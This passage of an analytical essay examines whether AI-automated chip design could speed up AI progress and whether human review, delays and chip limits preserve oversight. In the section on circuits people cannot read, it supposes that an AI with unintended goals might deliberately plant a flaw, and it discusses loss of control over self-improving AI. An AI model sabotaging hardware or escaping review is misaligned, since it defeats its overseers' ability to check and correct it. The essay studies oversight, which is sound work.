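Combining this with the 18-fold rise in yearly effort suggests that cumulative research has grown about 30-fold, or nearly five doublings. Dividing 25 doublings of density by five gives an r of about 5, close to Davidson's figure. This is more a check on the method than new evidence, because Davidson took the spending data from Bloom and colleagues, and density is not the same as calculation per dollar.

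The difference between yearly and cumulative research also affects how soon AI could speed up chip progress. If a year's work adds 6% to the total, AI would have to do about 17 times as much research as the whole industry does now to double the total in one year. Helping engineers with parts of their work would add far less. Davidson calculates that if research spending grew by 17% a year instead of about 5%, chips would take more than ten years to reach the corresponding rate of improvement. AI could shorten this lag only if it suddenly increased the amount of research, for instance if companies could run huge numbers of AI researchers as soon as the technology was good enough.

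### The odds of acceleration

Davidson and colleagues put the probability that the hardware loop alone would accelerate at about 65%. They give the software loop about 50% and the two together about 75%. These rough judgements are lower than an r of 4 might suggest because the estimate of r could be badly wrong.

Hardware and software loops are more likely to accelerate progress together than separately because their values of r add up. Research effort depends on effective compute, so gains in hardware and software multiply each other. If r were 0.6 for each loop, neither could accelerate alone, but together they would have an r of 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1. Even a weak hardware loop could therefore be enough to cause acceleration if the software loop were already close to the threshold.

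The odds don't rise further because the loops share some weaknesses. If more computing power stopped making AI more capable, hardware research would bring less benefit. If smarter AI turned out to be not much better at research, perhaps because experiments matter more than ideas, both loops would be weaker.

All these probabilities, including the 65% for the hardware loop, concern only whether acceleration is technologically possible once AI does the research, not whether it will happen. Davidson and colleagues set aside regulation, cultural resistance and other human bottlenecks, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* sets aside these and conflict. Both say the overall likelihood of acceleration is lower, but neither gives a figure.

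### How far chips could improve

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips could eventually become about a million times as energy-efficient as they are now. The estimate relies on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that the laws of physics require to erase a bit of information.

The limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Forethought assumes that one calculation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, mainly because two 8-bit numbers go in and only one comes out. An ideal chip could then do about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, so an ideal chip would be about 3 million times as efficient. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might be even more efficient.

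Most of this improvement would require a new kind of chip. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the current kind could improve only about 200-fold, or slightly less than eight doublings. At r = 4, eight doublings would take just under five years with no delay, and about 21 years with a 24-month wait after each one.

If each jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes a thousandfold rise in effective compute, the 200-fold improvement left in the current technology would provide only about three quarters of a jump, and the full six orders of magnitude would provide about two. Forethought thinks software could contribute another 12 orders of magnitude, although it is much less certain of that figure.

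These limits apply to calculation per joule, while Davidson's estimate of r is about calculation per dollar. Chips could keep getting cheaper after they stop getting more efficient. But cheaper chips help less when a company has run short of electricity, as OpenAI has.

### Is the current technology running out?

Several signs suggest chips are becoming harder to improve. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, only a few atoms across. Hennessy (2026), a Stanford computer scientist, notes in the slides for *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that the time between generations of manufacturing technology is increasing. He adds that the chip industry gave up its shared 25-year-old roadmap about ten years ago because the work had become too hard.

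Predictions that scaling is about to end have often been premature. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* started from the expectation of little further shrinking but found the data much stronger than expected. However, it also notes that a later industry roadmap had moved one milestone, a spacing of 8 nanometres between features, from 2028 to 2033. It leaves open whether progress had stalled or engineers kept finding easier improvements to make first.

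Engineers can also get more out of transistors of the same size. Hennessy says a specialised chip uses less energy to select its next operation and does more calculations for each piece of data it fetches. Rahman attributes the growth in AI chips' performance to specialised designs and better manufacturing. AI could find such design improvements without waiting for a new factory. But a company gets most of the benefit of specialising a chip only once, and accelerators are already highly specialised. AI improved circuits in Jalapeño and AMD's GPU by around 8% to 15%, far less than a doubling.

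If AI has to invent a replacement for today's transistors, past returns are a poor guide to future ones. Returns could initially be higher, because a new technology might have many easy improvements left. But the industry would first have to learn to mass-produce it, which could take far longer than moving to a new chip generation normally does.

### Experiments, factories and capital

Chips have helped to design better chips for decades, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions as an older feedback loop. Yet growth in computation per dollar slowed from 61% to 23% a year, even though r, the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of research input, was far above 1. This is probably because people still did nearly all the thinking, and their numbers did not double whenever chip performance did. For progress to accelerate, AI would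 have to replace most of that human work rather than assist with it.

Even then, faster thinking would not speed up experiments. A foundry's researchers test a new transistor by making it, and wafers take months to process. AI could choose experiments more carefully and replace some with simulations, but it would still have to wait for some results. The same 2026 paper treats the computing power needed for experiments as a serious friction in AI research generally. It concludes that feedback could overcome such frictions, but describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Chip research is a harder case because it needs factories and machines as well as computers.

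Forethought replies that the slowest kinds of research need not limit overall progress. It thinks that chip design and ASML's work on chip-printing machines contribute more to progress than basic materials science does, and that AI would speed up the quickest parts first. This is convincing for chip design but less so for ASML, whose new machines take much longer to come into use.

Economic models can allow for one scarce input holding back everything else. In Davidson's model of the wider economy, even an unlimited supply of thinking raises output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay the same. If chip research worked this way, AI would make it much faster, but the research would not keep accelerating until experiments and factories sped up too.

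In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about overcoming bottlenecks. In their model, progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In one simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

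That condition matters a great deal for hardware, because AI can take over a task such as planning an experiment without shortening the months it takes to process the wafers. Ord's result also applies to any model that reaches a singularity but leaves out the time each round takes. The six-year figure is better read as evidence that combined loops could be powerful than as a predicted date.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that past values of r could overstate how soon extra research would pay off. The usual models infer from historical growth how much a larger research workforce would achieve, but that growth took place over decades, while the number of human researchers rose slowly. If AI multiplied the workforce within a few months, many of the new researchers might duplicate one another's work or have to wait for earlier results.

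Past returns also depended on investment in factories. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that the industry spends about $70 billion a year on research and about $130 billion on factories and equipment. Davidson's r counts only research, although larger and more expensive factories probably account for some of the fall in the cost of calculation. If AI multiplied research without a similar increase in factory investment, each doubling of research would achieve less than it did in the past.

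Higher profits from AI could pay for the extra factories, as in the 2026 growth model, but they would take time to build. Davidson looked at how fast TSMC had expanded, how long factory construction takes, and how quickly countries increased munitions production in the Second World War. His best guess was that an all-out effort could raise chip production by about 22% a year, doubling it roughly every three years. The number of AI researchers could grow much faster than that, so if every generation of chips needed new factories, construction would soon limit the speed of the hardware loop.

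## Does keeping people in the design loop preserve time for oversight?

Keeping people in the chip-design loop would add little time today, because manufacturing and installation take up most of each cycle. A required human review would slow AI progress much more if factories became faster, or if it also covered software that companies can load onto chips they already own. People in the loop might also notice a dangerous mistake and refuse to go ahead, but people who supervise automated systems often miss errors.

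### The argument and its premises

The general argument is that slower progress gives people more chances to correct mistakes. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains in its textbook that if AI improves gradually, developers can refine their safety measures as they find problems, and governments and companies have time to coordinate. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should deliberately limit how fast AI capabilities advance "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

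*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) endorses a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which would forbid AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and participation.

These sources are mainly about AI research in general. Applied to chip design, the argument has four premises:

1. Human work sets a minimum length for each design cycle.
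2. That minimum slows the growth of AI capability.
3. People use the time gained for testing, safety research and lawmaking.
4. The people in the loop understand enough to recognise a bad step, and they can stop it.

A review that adds no time could still be worthwhile if the reviewers can stop a bad design. A delay could also be useful, even if the reviewers understand nothing, if other people use the time well.

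### Where engineers still step in

*Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes how engineers help an AI agent design a processor. The agent works from a blueprint, a structured file that lists every component and its connections and can run to more than 1,300 lines. For each component, the agent writes the code and a test. When a component fails, the agent proposes a fix but can't try it until an engineer approves. After a set number of failed attempts, such as three, the engineer can edit the code directly.

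The agent was good at writing individual components, and most of the serious errors appeared when it joined them. In one case, the part of the processor that decoded instructions and the part that carried them out used different codes for the same instruction. In another, the processor could not run because a file of instructions was missing. After the file was added, tests showed that several components expected data of different widths. Mohammed estimates that the agent automated more than 80% of the repetitive coding and first-pass checking, and compares it to a junior engineer.

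The approvals slow each cycle only because Mohammed chose to require them. In a separate experiment, Mohammed let the agent run from start to finish without human intervention. As agents get better at joining components, companies in a hurry will have more reason to do the same.

In other systems, people do most of their work before the agent starts. *CHIA* (2026) describes software for running hardware-design agents. An architect supplies an existing design to beat, a written specification and a set of tests, and the agent writes new versions and simulates them until one is good enough. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a test of agents as chip architects, found this arrangement useful because agents could improve a design once people had given them a simulator and a measure of success, but their judgement about the early choices was not yet reliable. Most could write an analysis of what the chip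 would be used for, but it was often generic and had no effect on their design.

Engineers therefore still have to make the early decisions, but they can make them once and then let an agent test hundreds of designs, so their work doesn't necessarily slow each round.

### Google DeepMind's figures

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report from Google DeepMind, provides some of the best evidence on how much AI developers still depend on people, although it concerns AI research and not chip design. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but found that AI was automating parts of the work while people remained involved.

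AI was completing 91.3% of code changes by September, but only 11.9% of changes were autonomous by the standard used in Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on the figures. The article counts a change as autonomous if a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88% or so, people set the direction, corrected the AI several times or rewrote important parts themselves.

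The 88% figure doesn't show that human work determines how fast a design progresses, or how carefully anyone checked the result. An engineer might spend five minutes giving three short instructions or a week rewriting a core module, and both count as human involvement. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording separately when a person takes control, corrects the AI, audits a result or approves a change. Separate records would show if a company needed fewer corrections while doing more audits, or the reverse.

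People can also stay involved while progress speeds up. In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu said people would keep oversight of the process. These accounts may not contradict the October report, which covered an earlier period and measured the whole research process.

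*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling AI development mathematically as a loop, with a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. Even when people do a substantial part of the work, most of the benefit of better AI can still carry through to research if they evaluate and use AI's contributions efficiently. Speed therefore depends on how long the work waits for people, not on how many take part.

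### What a 60-day review would add

Suppose an AI system could design a whole accelerator in 80 hours, the time Verkor's agent took to design the much smaller VerTQ circuit. If a rule required people to review the design for 60 days before tape-out, design and review would take about 63 days, and review would account for 95% of that time.

The review has a much smaller effect on the whole cycle. OpenAI expects about 25 months, or 760 days, between Jalapeño's tape-out and high-volume production. With an 80-hour design, the cycle would take 763 days without the review and 823 days with it, an increase of 8%. Lengthening a short stage has little effect on the total, just as shortening it did in the earlier Amdahl calculation.

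The table compares this with three other cases. In the third, manufacturing and deployment are ten times as fast. In the fourth, AI spends 80 hours improving software for existing chips, and the company then takes a week to test and install it.

| Case | Cycle without review | Cycle with review | Review's share of the cycle | Cycles in ten years, without and with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chip, to high volume | 763 days | 823 days | 7% | 4.8 and 4.4 |
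| New chip, to first deployment | 399 days | 459 days | 13% | 9.2 and 8.0 |
| New chip, with physical stages ten times as fast | 79 days | 139 days | 43% | 46 and 26 |
| Software for existing chips | 10 days | 70 days | 85% | 354 and 52 |

Most of the delay in producing a new chip already comes from manufacturing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that AI companies can't speed up the manufacture of better chips without limit, so manufacturing will slow self-improvement whether or not people take part in design.

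That brake could weaken. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* suggests that if better software made AI much more capable, AI could help print chips faster. In the third row of the table, the same 60-day review cuts the number of cycles by more than 40%. A review rule that seems pointless now could become important when the hardware loop starts to speed up.

The last row already describes real work. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), up to 36 AI agents at a time wrote kernels for an existing accelerator and tested them on the device. Agents wrote all the kernels and all the code that ran the loop. The human operator could intervene by submitting a task, and near the end told the agents to stop exploring and refine their best candidates. A 60-day review of every new kernel would greatly slow this kind of work. It would also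 be hard to justify, because most kernels make a small calculation slightly faster.

### Does each review slow down AI?

The table overstates the effect on a company that works on several chips at once. If OpenAI added 60 days to every project, each chip would arrive 60 days later, but the gap between one chip and the next would stay the same. The delays would add up only if the company could not start designing a chip until the previous chip was running the AI that would design it. A closed hardware loop would work this way, but today's projects overlap.

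A company could also carry out the review while the foundry makes the first chips. That takes about six months, so a 60-day review would not delay the schedule. The reviewers could still stop the chip before anyone used it, but they might hesitate because the company would already have paid for the masks, which can cost more than $30 million.

Even when reviews delay a chip, AI capability may keep growing because companies improve their software and buy more existing chips. Any estimate of how much the delay slows AI overall has to account for both.

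The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled a similar rule for AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that companies wait at first for 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports what the group's model predicts for this and two shorter delays:

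| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to a large training run | 2 to 3 days, for the arrival of dangerous capabilities | No separate figure |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and the first row assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Even so, many successive waits delay full automation by only about as long as a single wait, probably because AI still does only part of the research, so researchers lose little by using a slightly older model. The delay grows later, when AI does more of the work. The six-week delay has little effect because research continues during it.

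Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version for its own models and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that this is far too short. If Anthropic were six model generations away from losing control of its AI, Häggström calculates, the waits would delay that by only 84 days in total. This assumes no progress during the waits, but Anthropic's researchers could keep working with older models.

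The same calculation is discouraging for chips. Six 60-day reviews would gain about a year, but with one review per 823-day cycle, they would be spread over more than 13 years. If dangerous AI arrived within the next few years, a company might complete only one or two reviews before then.

### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. AI models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in sophisticated ways, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. Amodei says researchers can learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

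Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, and argues that many years of slowdown are necessary. Sixty days per chip is short compared with either estimate.

Some oversight work takes time no matter how many people do it. Legislators have to draft a law, consult people affected by it and hold votes. Safety researchers may need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Some faults in a model appear only after people have used it for weeks. Delaying a chip helps with this work only if it also delays the AI that the researchers or legislators are worried about.

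Other work goes faster with more people. If ten engineers need a year to read through a design, forty might manage it in three months. AI can help too, by running tests or pointing out suspicious code. For this work, a company could gain as much by hiring more reviewers as by waiting longer. It would have to hire people suited to each kind of review, since the engineers who review a chip are unlikely to be the people who test AI models for dangerous behaviour.

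Some oversight work requires access that outsiders lack. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that in Anthropic's long risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". More time would not help an outside researcher find something the company had left out. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they can check the company's safety practices and examine how it trains its models. This could begin at once, without delaying chip design.

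The time also has to be spent on oversight. During a 60-day review, a company could assign two engineers to read the design and put the rest of its effort into its next product. A rule that specified which tests must be completed before tape-out or deployment would be more useful than one that only set the number of days.

### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much when it is usually right. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this with students doing a simulated flight task, some of whom had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed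 the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

Chip engineers have more training than these students and usually more time, but they too would be looking for rare errors in the work of a system that is usually right. As AI agents improve, errors will become rarer and reviewers may pay less attention.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) found that AI can also make programmers too confident. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, they gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant used an OpenAI model that is now very old, and a current one would probably write safer code. But the overconfidence could persist, since better models give people more reason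 to trust them.

AI can help people review code too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code written by a language model. For naturally occurring errors, experts preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported faults that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone, while finding a similar number of real faults.

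These results support using AI alongside people, but they also make it harder to say what the person contributes. An engineer who reads only the problems that an AI reviewer has listed will miss whatever the AI misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 41% of errors, as the students with the computer did. About 17% of errors would get past both reviewers if they worked independently, but the share could be close to 41% if they relied on the same AI summary.

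The amount of material to review also matters. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. If review time has not grown, each line gets an eighth as much of it. Verkor has already found that human review is the main bottleneck in its chip-design work, so its engineers would be under pressure to approve designs faster.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes having an auditor question staff to test whether they understand the work that AI does for them. The paper warns that staff might study the code just before the audit, or use AI to produce answers they don't understand. Studying beforehand is less serious because staff would learn something about the code, but the audit would then overstate how well they understand the rest of their work.

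Experts disagree about how much automation will reduce human understanding. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a workshop where some participants expected automated AI research to impair people's ability to understand and control AI, while others regarded AI as another software tool. Chip designers have relied on tools for decades without checking every wire in a layout, but they could inspect how those tools worked and give them narrow tasks. An AI agent that chooses the architecture, designs the circuit and writes the tests makes many more decisions that people need to understand.

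### Circuits that people can't read

AI-designed circuits may be correct but hard to follow. Google's Jeff Dean described one AlphaEvolve circuit as counterintuitive, yet Google included it in a TPU. A reviewer who can't explain how a circuit works might miss a flaw in it, such as a wrong result for a rare combination of inputs or a way around a security feature. An AI system might introduce such a flaw by accident or, if it had goals its developers did not intend, on purpose.

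Formal verification is a partial answer, because it can use a mathematical proof to check a circuit that nobody understands. In the simplest case, equivalence checking, a tool searches for an input that makes a new circuit's output differ from that of a trusted old one. If it proves that no such input exists, the two circuits do the same calculation.

In one circuit, Gemini replaced two multiplications with one by checking the sign of q first. When q is −2, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 3, the original version calculates −2 and −6 and keeps the larger, −2. Because q is negative, Gemini's version multiplies it only by the minimum and also gets −2. An equivalence checker could prove that the two versions agree for every permitted input, so an engineer could accept the shortcut without working out why it is correct.

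This works best for small changes to existing circuits, like those AI made to TPU and Jalapeño arithmetic units. It helps less with a new architecture, which has no trusted version to compare against. Engineers then have to prove individual assertions instead, which doesn't check anything they didn't think to assert. Proofs about large circuits can also take too long to complete.

Mohammed recommends that AI agents write assertions stating what they think a design is meant to do. This could help engineers, because a list of assertions is usually much shorter than the circuit and easier to read. People would still need to check that the assertions describe what they want, since an agent that misreads the specification can repeat the mistake in its assertions. Ideally, people would write the most important assertions themselves before the agent begins.

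Even a perfect proof would cover only the chip, which can do every calculation correctly while running a dangerous AI model. An engineer who understands the whole circuit may know nothing about how that model behaves. Reviewing RTL is therefore a good way to find faulty or sabotaged hardware, but it doesn't help much in judging whether more powerful AI is safe. For that, reviewers would need to know how much computing power the chip would add, which models would use it, and how those models had done in safety tests.

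### Delay, understanding and the power to stop

A human in the loop can slow the work, understand it or stop it, but in many arrangements they can do only one or two of these.

| Arrangement | Delay | Understanding | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed waiting period | Yes | Only if people use the wait to study the system | No, because work resumes when the period ends |
| Quick sign-off by a manager | Very little | Very little | Yes, but the manager may rarely use it |
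| Engineer approves each fix, as in Mohammed's system | Yes, during design | Of the circuit | Yes, over the circuit |
| Review while the foundry makes the chips | None | Yes, if the reviewers are capable | Yes, before deployment |
| Independent evaluators inside the company | None required | Yes, with enough access | Not in Amodei's description of the role |

The power to stop a chip design is of little use if the person who holds it has too much to lose by using it. An engineer who rejects a chip may delay a product worth billions of dollars and have to justify the decision to the people who wanted it. The engineer may have only a suspicion that something is wrong, while the financial loss from a delay is obvious. A reviewer who didn't work for the chip team would find it easier to refuse, and if the team had to show that the design is safe, the reviewer wouldn't have to prove that it is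 dangerous.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* would require human oversight of AI research until developers have a strong safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough without that oversight. It doesn't accept approval by another AI system as a substitute, because nobody has yet shown that AI review is adequate. Under such a rule, people would keep the power to stop the work even if their involvement no longer improved the design or slowed the work down.

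## Would slower chip progress reduce the risk or move it elsewhere?

Slower chip progress would probably reduce the risk a little, but AI would keep advancing through better software and larger numbers of existing chips. If chip technology stopped improving, AI progress that takes three years at recent rates would take about three and a half. A limit on chip progress would matter more if AI began to improve chips much faster than people do, or if the limit also restricted how many chips factories make.

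### Bostrom's case for slower hardware

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case against faster hardware in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarises. He argued that faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, leaving people less time to learn how to control it. Hardware and software can also partly replace each other, so a developer with enormous computing power can succeed with brute-force methods that nobody fully understands, while one with less would have to understand more first.

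Bostrom also worried about what would happen after machine intelligence arrived. With plenty of spare hardware, it could become more capable very quickly, and people would have less chance to respond or to limit how much hardware it could reach. Cheap hardware would also help small projects compete, and Bostrom thought these were less likely to care about safety. He saw some benefit in a fast transition, because it makes a single dominant power more likely than a dangerous contest among several, but on balance he judged faster hardware progress to be bad.

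The point about brute force has held up well. Developers have made models more capable partly by training larger ones on more data, and they still can't fully explain how those models work. But this also weakens the case for slowing chip progress now, because developers would still know the methods that already work.

Bostrom considers everyone who might ever live in reaching his verdict. People who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to want faster progress, since advanced technology might save some people now living from death. The reading group's guide adds that this reason weakens once medicine has a modest chance of greatly extending lives, because people would then have more to lose in a catastrophe.

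Waiting may carry its own risks. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections the guide reports, points out that astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but no sign of another civilisation. Something may stop civilisations from spreading through space, and it probably isn't AI, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would be just as visible. If that obstacle still lies ahead of us, people should worry more about disasters that could happen before powerful AI arrives. However, the obstacle may be in our past. Life may hardly ever begin, in which case the lack of visible civilisations is not evidence about the risks of delay.

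### Chips as a visible bottleneck

Hardware is also easier to slow than software, because making chips takes large factories and a lot of time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. The largest data centres can take longer. Meta's Hyperion, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years.

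*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint on how fast companies can add computing power. A further limit on production would take effect quickly because companies have few spare chips.

Lost factory time is also hard to recover. For this reason, one commenter on the 2023 essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* prefers pausing chip factories to pausing the training of AI models. The commenter argues that if a large factory opens five years late, its owner can't catch up the way a software company could. A chipmaker could later build several factories at once, but each would still take years.

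These advantages apply to making chips, not to designing them. Verkor's agent designed the VerTQ circuit in about 80 hours, and outsiders would have had no way of noticing. A ban on AI chip design would therefore target a step almost as easy to hide as software research. But a new design adds no computing power until a foundry manufactures it, so a limit at that stage would keep most of the benefit of visibility.

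### How far software could go on existing chips

A limit on chips might not address the more immediate danger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI could become dramatically more capable on existing hardware. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, so about eight training rounds would fit between Jalapeño's tape-out and its high-volume production.

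Recent growth rates show how little of today's progress depends on better chips. Forethought cites an estimate that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year. The speed of AI chips has grown by about 36% a year. If chips stopped improving and everything else continued, growth would fall only to:

10 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 7.4 times a year

If chips stopped improving, a thousandfold rise in effective compute, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take about five and a half months longer than the three years it takes now. Better algorithms and larger purchases of chips account for the rest of the growth. If AI took over chip research and the pace of chip improvement doubled or tripled, a limit would prevent more progress.

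Software research also uses computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If experiments are the bottleneck, slowing the supply of chips slows software too. Economists describe this with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other. With equal weight on each input, it is:

speed of progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of research labour, including work by AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Both are 1 today. The number ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, extra labour helps less and less unless computing power also grows. Even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could then speed up progress by a factor of only 2^(−1/ρ) on today's chips:

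| ρ | Greatest possible speed with today's computing power | Greatest possible speed with twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 32 times today's | 64 times today's |
| −0.5 | 4 times today's | 8 times today's |
| −1 | 2 times today's | 4 times today's |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the ceiling at about 30 times today's pace for the first of these values. At that speed, AI would make a year's progress in about 12 days on existing chips, so limiting new ones would do little to prevent a crisis. If ρ were −1, computing power would limit progress to about twice today's pace, and restricting chips would be one of the most effective ways to slow it. Epoch AI, which Forethought quotes, agrees that the length of any software-driven acceleration depends crucially on how well one of the two inputs can substitute for the other.

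People who favour slowing chip progress can also reply that software improvements alone may not take AI very far. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software rapidly improves by a factor of about 1,000 and then runs short of easy gains, so later progress depends on chips and factories. A hardware limit would not prevent the first surge, but it could give people years to deal with the results before the next one.

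### When a hardware overhang builds up

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power much larger than current AI software can use well. A later software advance could exploit all of it at once, so AI might become far more capable very quickly. People first raised this possibility as a reason to consider slowing chip progress, though it is now often used to argue against slowing AI.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the claim that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, explains their conclusion that an early breakthrough would lead to fairly gradual change and a late one to sudden change. If computing power is the main limit, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the machines its developers can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and the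 growth of hardware will then limit progress. If software is the main limit, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ingredient, so they can immediately run many copies or a much faster version once they find it.

Sandberg thought software might well limit AI progress. Hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. He mentioned "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law" as protection against a late, sudden breakthrough, but asked who would want to slow it.

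Today's chip shortage points towards the more gradual case, since AI developers are using nearly all the computing power they can get. But the change would not be entirely gradual, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy. The machines that trained it could run a great many copies as soon as training ended.

An overhang would be more likely if governments paused the training of large models but let companies keep buying chips. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated its size after a three-year pause. Three generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last, would make hardware 64 times as good. Better algorithms would contribute at least another factor of 64, and doubling spending each year would contribute a factor of eight. Developers could then suddenly train a model with about 32,000 times as much effective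 compute as before the pause.

The hardware figure is much too high. At 36% a year, chips would become only about 2.5 times as fast in three years, which reduces the total to about 1,300. That is still slightly more than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The table uses the commenter's other figures to show how the total depends on what stops:

| What stops for three years | What continues | Sudden rise when the pause ends |
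|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Better chips, more chips, better algorithms | About 1,300-fold |
| Large training runs and improvements to chips | More chips, better algorithms | About 500-fold |
| Large training runs and all chip production | Better algorithms | About 64-fold |
| Improvements to chips only | Large training runs, more chips, better algorithms | None, because companies use each gain as it arrives |

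The usual objection to pausing AI is that it creates a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could use all at once when the pause ends. Most of that overhang comes from factories producing more chips rather than better ones. If the factories stop, only unused algorithms accumulate. Limiting chip improvement alone does not create an overhang, so the objection does not apply to it.

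AI would keep improving while a rule barred it from designing chips, and once the rule ended, it might make several generations' worth of improvements in one design. But the new chip would still take about two years to reach high-volume production, so governments would have far more warning than if the chips were already in data centres.

### Does the overhang argument hold up?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that even a pause in training would produce a smaller jump than people expect, because chipmakers would expect fewer sales and invest less in research and factories, and fewer people would work on AI. Commenters replied that chipmakers would still have plenty of customers, including gamers and companies that run existing AI models. Their reply is stronger today than in 2023. OpenAI designed Jalapeño entirely for running models, so a pause in training would not remove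 the reason for making it.

Other technologies offer little support for the idea of an overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs for cases where progress paused for an outside reason and then quickly returned to its old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid progress followed, though speeds did not quite return to the earlier trend. A later discussion under the same title adds that something similar may have happened to the US navy between the world wars, but not to the navies of the other great powers.

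One explanation is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary ban on experiments that combine DNA from different sources. A conference the next year replaced it with strict guidelines, some of which scientists later relaxed. Investors and skilled workers may also have left by the time a ban ends. Supporters of nuclear power expect lighter regulation to cut construction costs perhaps tenfold, while the trend of the 1960s would suggest a millionfold cut.

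AI may be an exception to the historical pattern. A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the historical record, and it supports slowing hardware by including chip production in any pause.

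### Who would hold power on each path

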